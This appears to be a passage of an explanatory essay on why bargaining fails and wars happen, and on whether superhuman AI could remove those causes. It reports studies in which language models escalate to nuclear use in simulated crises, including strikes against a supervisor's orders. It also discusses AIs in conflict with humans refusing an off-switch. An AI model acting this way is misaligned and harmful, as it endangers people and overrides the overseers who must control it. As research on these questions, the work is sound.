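If one side's strength is secret, there may be no proposal that both sides would always prefer to war. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, and each side loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins. A is equally likely to be strong, with a 75 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 per cent chance, and only A knows which. A strong A expects 70 from war, so it will not settle for less. A weak A can pretend to be strong, so any procedure that always keeps the peace must give it at least 70 too. That leaves B with at most 30. But B wins half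 the time on average, so it expects 45 from war and would rather fight.

In this example, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that any procedure both sides would willingly enter must end in war at least 37.5 per cent of the time, even if they can sign a treaty that neither can break. A weak state will admit its weakness only if pretending to be strong risks war. If the two costs added up to 25 or more, B would accept the bad deal and a procedure could keep the peace every time.

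### Promises that nobody can enforce

Once a war begins, the fighting shows who is stronger. Jackson and Morelli therefore expect wars caused by private information to end fairly soon if the two sides can make enforceable deals. Wars may last much longer when one side cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement. They think such commitment problems are probably the most common reason bargaining fails.

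A commitment problem can arise without secrets or mistakes. In a simple example, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize for both periods, while the winner of a war in the second keeps it for that period only. A has a 90 per cent chance of winning in the first period but only a 20 per cent chance in the second, because B is growing stronger. Both sides know all of this.

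| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| The most generous peace that B can credibly offer | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1 in each period | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. To prevent this, B can offer A at most the whole prize in the first period. But in the second period B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will not settle for less, and A will get at most 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

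Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row of the table to war. It fails because A knows that B would not keep a promise to accept 0.1 in the second period when it could get 0.7 by fighting. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack.

Foresight makes this problem worse. If A cared only about the first period, it would take the whole prize, worth 1, rather than fight a war worth 0.8. If there were ten later periods instead of one, and A's chance stayed at 20 per cent throughout them, attacking at once would be worth 9.8 and peace at most 3.1. The threat of later punishment could keep the peace in the repeated treaty game, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that it does not work here because the loser of the war is out of the game. A government might reason the same way about a rival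 that was close to building a superintelligence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the argument to AI systems whose power keeps growing.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon doubts that this motive is usually enough by itself to cause a war. In 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but their fear of its growing power made them more willing to risk war.

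Giving up territory can create a similar problem if the land makes its new owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. That distrust may have helped cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

A large advantage from striking first can also make a peaceful deal impossible. Take the original oilfield, but suppose that A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it strikes first and 45 per cent if B does. A now needs at least 75 − 10 = 65 to accept peace, and B needs at least 55 − 15 = 40. Together they need 105, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if given the chance. He suspects that an advantage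 this large is rare. A smaller one would still narrow the bargaining range.

### Thrones, holy places and leaders who do not pay

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Two princes cannot each have half a throne, and Baliga and Sjöström cite an argument that disputes over sacred places allow no compromise because each side will accept only complete victory. Fearon is sceptical, because governments can offer one another money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to share out construction contracts.

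A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the oilfield would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 25 from war. But the loser would still have an army and might reject the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Domestic politics can also rule out a compromise. A dispute over which prince should rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War in 1870, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns.

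The argument so far treats each state as if it were one person. But the leader who decides on a war may gain from it while soldiers fight it and taxpayers fund it. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) compares a leader's potential gains and losses from a war with those of the whole country. If each leader's incentives match their country's, and treaties are enforceable, there is always some payment that would prevent the war. If a leader's incentives differ enough from the country's, there may be no such payment.

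In the oilfield example, if neither leader bears any of the costs, war is worth 60 to A's leader and 40 to B's. The range of shares for A that both leaders would accept shrinks from 50–75 to exactly 60. If A's leader also values the glory of victory at 20, war is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72 to that leader, and no division of 100 can satisfy both, because B's leader still needs 40. Greater intelligence would not change the mind of A's leader, because the war is in that leader's interest. More intelligent citizens might remove such a leader, but they might also choose one deliberately because, as Jackson and Morelli observe, a leader known to be eager for war can get better terms from other countries.

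They also show that a third country can make every agreement unstable. Suppose three equally strong countries share the world's resources, and any two can conquer the third at little cost. Under any treaty, at least one country must have a third of the resources or more. The other two would gain by attacking it and dividing everything between them, even if there were no secrets and the treaty was enforceable.

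### How much of war is error?

Many historians and psychologists would reply that real leaders do not reason like this. They overrate their armies, misread their enemies, want revenge, and believe in causes that no settlement could satisfy. If such errors and passions start many wars, better minds might prevent some.

Fearon concedes that disagreements about strength may owe more to the limits of human reasoning than to military secrets. If secrets were the main cause, a leader whose opponent stood firm should conclude that the opponent was probably stronger than expected, and diplomatic records should contain remarks to that effect. Fearon knew of no clear example, although leaders very often revise their views of how willing the other side is to fight.

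Baliga and Sjöström have a partial answer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who blamed wars on disagreements about strength, noticed that leaders often become gloomier just before a war. A rational leader who had just learned that the enemy was willing to fight would also become gloomier. But Blainey thought the earlier confidence came from moods with no basis in fact, and a low mood is weaker evidence of careful reasoning than a written estimate would be.

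Jackson and Morelli doubt that religion, revenge and ideology explain as many wars as people think. The Crusaders, for example, divided the conquered land among themselves and went on fighting one another in Europe. Jackson and Morelli also argue that the Munich Agreement of 1938 failed because nobody could hold Hitler to it, and that it would have failed even without his racial beliefs. This seems too simple, because a government that wants to destroy a people has nothing to offer them, even if it would keep a treaty. Jackson and Morelli themselves accept that nobody can bargain with some zealots. But such cases do not clearly support the sufficiency claim, because more intelligent zealots might only pursue the same aim more efficiently.

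Errors can also affect how people who do not make them behave. If a rational government thinks there is even a small chance that its neighbour is mad, it may arm itself. The neighbour, also rational, sees this and does the same. Jackson and Morelli describe how this can continue until each side is ready to strike first because it fears the other will.

Blattman (2022), in *Why We Fight*, brings the two kinds of explanation together. Blattman, an economist who has studied street gangs as well as states, begins with the fact that most enemies hate each other in peace because war costs so much. He then looks for reasons why a society or its leaders might ignore those costs or be willing to pay them. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*, list his five answers:

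- leaders who bear few of the costs of war
- intangible rewards, such as revenge
- uncertainty about the other side's strength or resolve
- commitment problems
- misperceptions, such as failing to see the world through other people's eyes

Only the last of these, misperception, is plainly a failure of thinking. Better reasoning might reduce uncertainty somewhat, but a clever enemy would still have reason to bluff. Unaccountable leaders and commitment problems depend on institutions and the balance of power, and the desire for revenge is a matter of what people want. Misperception could still be involved in most wars, even though it is only one of the five causes. But New Books Network's *Christopher Blattman, "Why We Fight"*, a summary of the book, warns against seeing war only as a series of errors, accidents and emotions.

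Accidents don't always cause wars. In an E-International Relations interview, Blattman recalls that India accidentally fired a cruise missile at Pakistan two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and calm followed. War between two nuclear powers would be so ruinous that their bargaining range is very wide, which leaves room for a settlement even after a blunder. Luck also plays a part. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified make war possible but not certain, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

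Mistakes and strategic problems can combine to cause a war that neither would have caused alone. In the oilfield dispute, suppose each side overestimates its own chance of winning by 10 points. A then wants at least 60 and B will offer up to 65, so they can still agree. The limits are the same if both sides judge the odds correctly but striking first adds 10 points to the attacker's chance. If both problems occur together, A wants at least 70 and B will offer only 55, so they cannot agree. Correcting the overestimates would make peace possible again. But correcting mistakes would not help in the two-period case, where A attacks because it has judged everything correctly.

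## Which causes of war could superhuman minds remove?

Better reasoning alone would not do much to prevent wars that opponents fight because they keep secrets or don't believe each other's promises. A superhuman mind that ran on a computer might still help, because its rivals could in principle inspect it, whereas nobody can inspect a president's mind.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay by Clifton, gives a reason for optimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could take over most human work. Two AGIs could copy themselves and let each other examine the copies until each knew what the other had committed to do. They could also build a new system together whose only aim was to carry out their treaty. The essay is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022).

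### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that reading an opponent's code can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

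Suppose B hands in Tennenholtz's program in the arms treaty game. If A hands in the same text, the programs match, so both keep the limit and A gets 3. If A hands in anything else, B's program breaks the limit and A gets at most 1. So A does best to hand in the same program, and the same reasoning applies to B. They can keep the treaty without future rounds, goodwill or police, because any plan to cheat would show up in the text before either side had moved.

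A treaty that takes effect only when both parliaments ratify the same text is a rough human equivalent. But a government can ratify a treaty and then cheat, while in Tennenholtz's game the text itself carries out the action. The method depends heavily on that assumption. To use it for nuclear weapons, each side would have to know that the code it had read controlled the other's missiles and that nobody could replace that code later.

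The method is also brittle, since one extra space in the text would end cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids the need for exact copies by using programs that try to prove things about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. Different programs of this kind mostly cooperate with one another too, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

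Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents, as rival governments would. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

Kalai and colleagues extended the idea in 2010 to conditional commitments in general, where each player can bind itself to an action that depends on the others' commitments, or decline to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that players have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

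In theory, a program that its owner could never change could remove a declining state's reason to attack while it is still strong. In the two-period example, A would have no reason to attack if B could install such a program to accept a share of 0.1 in the second period. This would be a large gain if commitment problems are as common as Jackson and Morelli think.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents determined to hold it down. In the treaty game that minimum is 1. An arrangement in which B always keeps the limit and A breaks it half the time gives A 4 and B 1.5, and it is just as stable as the fair one. The theorem therefore shows that peace is possible, but it doesn't determine the terms. The programs also protect only against a player who deviates alone. If any two of three equal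 countries can conquer the third, two of them could submit new programs together, and the third couldn't punish them enough to stop them.

### Proving strength without giving away secrets

Inspection might also end wars that come from private information. In the dispute where only A knows whether its chance of winning is 75 or 25 per cent, no procedure can always keep the peace if B has to rely on A's word. If A could prove its strength, the two sides could always agree. A strong A would get 70 to 80 of the prize of 100, a weak A would get 20 to 30, and both sides would prefer these deals to fighting.

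A weak A would rather prove nothing, but B could infer weakness from A's silence, because a strong A would want to prove its strength. Economists call this "unraveling", and it means that the ability to prove something is often enough to reveal the truth.

Unraveling can fail when proof of strength would also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so the rival holds back as long as it has to guess. Inspectors assessing the country's army would also discover the weak point, so even a country with a strong army might refuse to let them in. If the rival then thinks the army is probably weak, it will make a low offer, and a country with a strong army will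 reject the offer and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side installs a device that reveals that side's secrets only if the rival's device will reveal secrets in return and carry out the agreed settlement. A rival that kept open the option of a surprise attack would learn nothing. They prove that with such devices there is always an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted. This avoids the limit set by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the devices can check each side's claims, so the settlement does not have to reward honesty.

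They also show how to build the devices from programs that simulate one another. If each program always simulated the other before acting, the simulations would never end. So each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise cooperates only if the other does. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 per cent, cheating gains at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

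The programs still need a way to read each other without leaking what they read. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed computer in which copies of two AIs examine each other's full code and report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would delete everything on it. They treat the whole scheme as an ideal and say that no existing institution or AI system comes close to the transparency it requires.

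### Checking missiles and laboratories

Most arms agreements concern physical objects, which someone has to check. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, collected early ideas about how AI might help. For example, it might reward truthful sharing of information, or provide a precise language for contracts under which each country disarms only if the others do.

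Even weak inspection can sometimes deter cheating. Suppose that in the repeated treaty game, inspectors have the same chance of catching a breach in every round and never raise a false alarm, and that the treaty ends for good if they catch one. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, governments do better by complying as long as inspectors would catch at least one breach in nine. If it is 60 per cent, inspectors must catch at least two in three. Ordinary inspectors with satellites might catch one in nine breaches of a missile treaty. A superhuman inspector would help most where the banned weapon is easy to hide, like a virus, or where governments doubt that the treaty will last.

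An inspector who can locate every mobile missile can also tell an air force where to aim. Clarke and Whittlestone warn of this danger to nuclear deterrence, and add that AI could help an attacker hide its identity. A sealed computer might report only that the number of missiles was within the limit, but its sensors would still exist, and either side could build a second set for military use.

### Clashing commitments and threats

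Perfect commitment would create its own danger, because the two sides could bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Suppose A installs a program that cooperates only on the terms that give A 4 and B 1.5, and B installs one that cooperates only on the reverse terms. Neither program's condition is met, so both break the limit and each side gets 1. Clifton calls such demands incompatible commitments and argues that better inspection would not fully prevent them, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have done. Each side also has a reason to commit first, because if A's program is already fixed and B can see it, B does better to accept 1.5 than to get 1.

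In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way to limit the damage. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the game would otherwise have gone, so the two sides can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Two states in a crisis, each able to stand firm or give way, are in much the same position. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

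| | Original crisis | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A stands firm, B gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A gives way, B stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement, each side writes down its choice, and a binding agreement turns the two choices into actions and payments. The money comes from a complete concession by B, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B, and which B would never choose by itself. If A writes "stand firm" and B writes "give way", B makes this concession and A pays B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "stand firm", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash and a 7 in 12 chance that both give way.

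Each payoff in the replacement game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. In both games, a side should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below one in six. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players would make the same choices in both games, in which case neither side can lose by switching. The assumption seems reasonable for machines that maximise expected payoffs, but human leaders might stand firm more readily once a clash was less terrible, even though the rewards had shrunk in proportion.

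The two sides also have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and they may quarrel over that too. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to settle on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) suggests programs that "renegotiate" by making their usual demands and, if these clash, switching to an outcome that is better for both sides.

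Threats pose a similar difficulty, because a bully whose code proves that it will carry out a threat is more frightening than one that only says it will. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might therefore make aggressive commitments more attractive. Clifton adds that a partial improvement could be worse than none, because agents that can commit more credibly might make, and so carry out, more threats.

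One proposed defence against blackmail is a surrogate goal. An AI's designers would make it take threats to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds on a computer, as seriously as threats against what its owners really value. A blackmailer could then get just as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and if the threat failed and the blackmailer carried it out, nobody would suffer.

### Would plenty remove the motive?

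Some optimists expect superhuman minds to bring peace more simply, by ending the scarcity that Wilson hoped to escape in space. If machines made energy, food and living space plentiful, people would have less reason to kill for them.

Abundance could also give both sides more to lose. In the two-period example, A attacks because each side would lose only 0.1 from fighting. If each would lose more than 0.3, B could credibly offer A enough to prevent the attack. But this works only if the losses from war grow faster than the prize. If every number in the example were ten times larger, A would still attack.

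Some things that states fight over cannot be made plentiful. Only one state can be the most powerful in the world, however rich the others get, and believers would not accept a copy of a holy city in place of the original. Security is also partly relative, because a richer neighbour can arm faster. Nor does wealth remove every defensive reason for wanting territory. A richer Soviet Union would have had the same reason to want the Finnish islands near Leningrad.

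The poorest people don't do most of the fighting for a cause, judging by Krueger and Malečková's figures on Hezbollah. But wealth does make compensation easier, so abundance would probably prevent some wars over oil or farmland. It would do much less to prevent wars that start because a country's growing strength frightens its neighbours.

### When advanced AIs would still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight even if they could in principle inspect and bind one another. First, the ability to start a destructive war might arrive before the ability to examine another system or design a trustworthy successor, which would leave early AGIs little better than humans at avoiding war. Second, a system that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its competitors at a critical moment. Third, some minds might be too complicated to check. If the only way to learn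 how hard a rival would fight was to simulate it in thousands of situations, inspection could be impractical.

The first two reasons are about timing, so the distant future could still be peaceful. They are still serious, because a war during the transition might mean there is no distant future. Hammond and colleagues likewise list information asymmetries and commitment problems among the main risk factors when many advanced AI systems interact.

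No commitment device can help if the parties want to fight. Clifton thinks extreme cases of pure spite, where one agent wants another to do badly for its own sake, are unlikely. Milder spite still shrinks the bargaining range. Suppose each side in the oilfield dispute values a two-point loss to its enemy as much as a one-point gain for itself. The range of shares for A then shrinks from 50–75 to about 58–67. If each side values the enemy's loss as much as its own gain, the only division left gives A 62.5, which is no better than war for either side.

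Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent can succeed by harming its opponents as well as by doing well itself. Careful developers could avoid such training, but a government that wanted a ruthless military system might choose it, and a leader who expected to profit from war could have a commitment device programmed accordingly.

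*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for usually training and testing AI systems against things that do not react, such as stored text, fixed scoring rules and fixed exams. After release, a system meets people, institutions and other machines that change their behaviour in response to it. The more aggressively it exploits patterns in their past behaviour, the faster those patterns change. In one imagined example, three AI booking services do exactly what their designers asked, making phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are officially full.

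An optimist could answer that a superintelligence would foresee how others would react, as a good chess player does. Trivedi and colleagues exclude this partly by definition, since their extreme case is a machine that can predict everything except the response to its own arrival. Real training may not leave such a precise gap. Their stronger argument is that many situations have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others, so a machine that predicts its rivals perfectly may still be stuck in a bad one. They want developers to train and test AI among other agents that adapt to it, which would be sensible even if their prediction is wrong.

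### AIs against humans

Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds. In a conflict between AIs and humans, only the AIs could open their minds to inspection, and people might not understand what they found. Goldstein argues that both information failures and commitment problems would be worse in such a conflict than in one between human states.

Governments can estimate a human enemy's strength by counting its tanks and studying its earlier wars. They would have no earlier war with AIs to study, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its test scores. Germs would not harm machines, and attacks on computer networks might matter more than territory. Goldstein acknowledges that the two sides would not necessarily disagree about their chances just because those chances are hard to estimate, since both might be equally unsure. But AIs and humans may weigh evidence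 differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of winning close to 100 per cent.

Growing AI power would give humans a motive to strike early, and some obvious compromises would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs immediately, while allowing AIs to improve themselves would soon leave humans less able to enforce the rest of the bargain. However, Goldstein notes that in another of Fearon's models, rational opponents can often keep the peace by adjusting their bargain as power gradually shifts. The danger is greatest if AI abilities jump suddenly.

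Goldstein also fears that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human armies often observe limits that both sides recognise without negotiation, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing ours, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

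Some of Goldstein's remedies are conventional, such as measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth. Others would give the two sides more in common. Humans could grant AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, with a border to respect. They could also publish a "price list", an idea borrowed from Szilard, matching each human city to a particular cluster of computers. Property rights for AIs would encourage trade, which gives both sides more to lose, and a vote would give AIs a peaceful way to pursue their interests. Each of these would also give power to systems that, by assumption, have goals that conflict with ours.

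Optimists can point out that Goldstein starts from the observation that most conflicts never become wars, because both sides lose by fighting. That applies to AIs as long as people can still hurt them. Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a bargaining model explains little about conflict between sides as unequal as a person and an anthill. If a superintelligence were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, the prospect of war would give it no reason to accept less than everything, though it might still leave people in peace simply because it wanted to.

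## How do today's AI systems behave in conflicts and as mediators?

Researchers can't yet test whether a superintelligence would keep the peace, but they can test whether language models become more peaceful as they become more capable. So far, they have not done so reliably. Trivedi and colleagues think much of the AI industry is betting that cooperation will improve with capability, as programming skill did. In experiments, some very capable models have launched imaginary nuclear weapons almost every time they had the chance, and a change of wording can make the same model more or less aggressive.

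### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary countries dealt with one another for fourteen days. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began in calm, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first and built up their countries' armed forces, and none de-escalated significantly later.

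In the calm scenario tested by Rivera and colleagues, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of the actions of its more capable successor, GPT-4. They made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4's peacefulness therefore seems to have come largely from training in how to behave, more than from its greater capability.

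More recent models fought much harder in a more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

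At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through a simulated accident and once because Gemini chose it. After one side took a nuclear step, the other became less aggressive only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

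GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one and lost every time to both rivals, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won six out of eight against the other models. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more of it. In one game, Gemini predicted a purely conventional attack on the very turn that GPT-5.2 began a large nuclear campaign. The change fits the theory of repeated games with a known last round. GPT-5.2 would have looked the most peaceful of the three in a safety test without deadlines. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, whose other features may have contributed.

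The games left little room for peace. Every one ended with a winner and a loser, so a player whose only goal was to win could gain nothing from a compromise. In every game about rising and declining powers, the models also argued that they had to act before the balance of power shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. But this is weak evidence that they reached that reasoning on their own, because in at least one of those games a player had been told that the opportunity might not come again.

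In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got much calmer results. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, set their own aims, and could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict became nuclear.

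They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may also escalate because they learn from scholars, who write more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. Both explanations may be partly right. But if the aim a model is given matters most, careful training will have a limited effect, because a government that used such a system in a real dispute would probably tell it to win.

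### A strike on a defenceless enemy

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest over a resource. If Alpha launches, it destroys its opponent and wins at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The scenario has three versions, in which Alpha will lose unless it launches, is level with its opponent, or will win without launching. Touchent ran each version thirty times on each of nine models. The table shows how often six of them launched when the prompt was in English.

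| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompt pushed the models towards launching, because it described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and it didn't mention civilians. Even so, when Alpha was going to win anyway, GPT-5.2 destroyed a defenceless country all thirty times.

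The three Claude models are the most informative comparison because the same company made them. Haiku, the smallest, launched least often overall but sometimes did so when there was no need. Opus, the largest, launched in nine out of ten cases when nothing else would bring victory, and never otherwise. If ability explains the difference, it made Opus better at using violence when its goal required it and avoiding it otherwise. That would spare some victims but would not stop a determined aggressor.

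The prompt's language also made a large difference. When Touchent wrote the prompt in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero in the version where Alpha was winning anyway, and from 93 to 17 per cent when the sides were level. Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or the lives of millions, although the prompt did not. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki influenced the model, but could not examine the training data to check.

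In a further test, Touchent kept the winning version and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. A general should not rely on a safeguard that depends on the language of the analysis. Five of the other models launched most of the time in every language.

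### The same question, asked five times

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so AI systems are more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models would advise real countries to do in 151 imaginary situations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

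The researchers put every question to each model five times. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most eight percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more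 when the prompt stressed coercion, while language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide a willingness to bargain. Gemini and another model, GLM, rejected about 70 per cent of arms-control agreements when they could only cooperate or refuse. Jensen and colleagues then added the option "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. On arms control, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate conditionally. The original test could not record this conditional cooperation, which is how a sensible state plays the repeated treaty game.

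### Does more reasoning bring more cooperation?

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. But most of the evidence on reasoning comes from simpler games.

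*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with simpler ones from the same four companies. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, it used a public goods game, in which four players each keep their points or give them to a common fund. The fund doubles and everyone gets an equal share. A giver gets back half a point for each point given, so a selfish player keeps everything, although all four would be better off if everyone gave. The table shows how often each model cooperated in a hundred trials.

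| Company | Prisoner's dilemma: simpler model | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning model | Public goods: simpler model | Public goods: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

In every pair of models, the reasoning model cooperated less than the simpler one, though the difference was very small for Anthropic's Claude. Reasoning also lowered cooperation within a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o, OpenAI's simpler model, work through the public goods game in fifteen steps, its rate of giving fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

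Each of these games lasted one round, and a selfish player does best in a single round by keeping the points, so the reasoning models may just have been better at game theory. But they also did badly when the game lasted ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players, OpenAI's reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from what its partners gave. Each owner would therefore have a reason to pick o1, even though everyone earns less if all of them do, which is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

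Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. The high-scoring students at Warwick, who cooperated more than the others in a repeated game, had far better reason to expect another round. Telling the models that another round was likely would make the test of foresight fairer.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for fifteen rounds. In each round, every player had twenty tokens to keep or contribute, and could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. The simpler models contributed about 14 to 19 tokens on average, compared with about 18 for people in an earlier experiment. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed only about 5 and 9.

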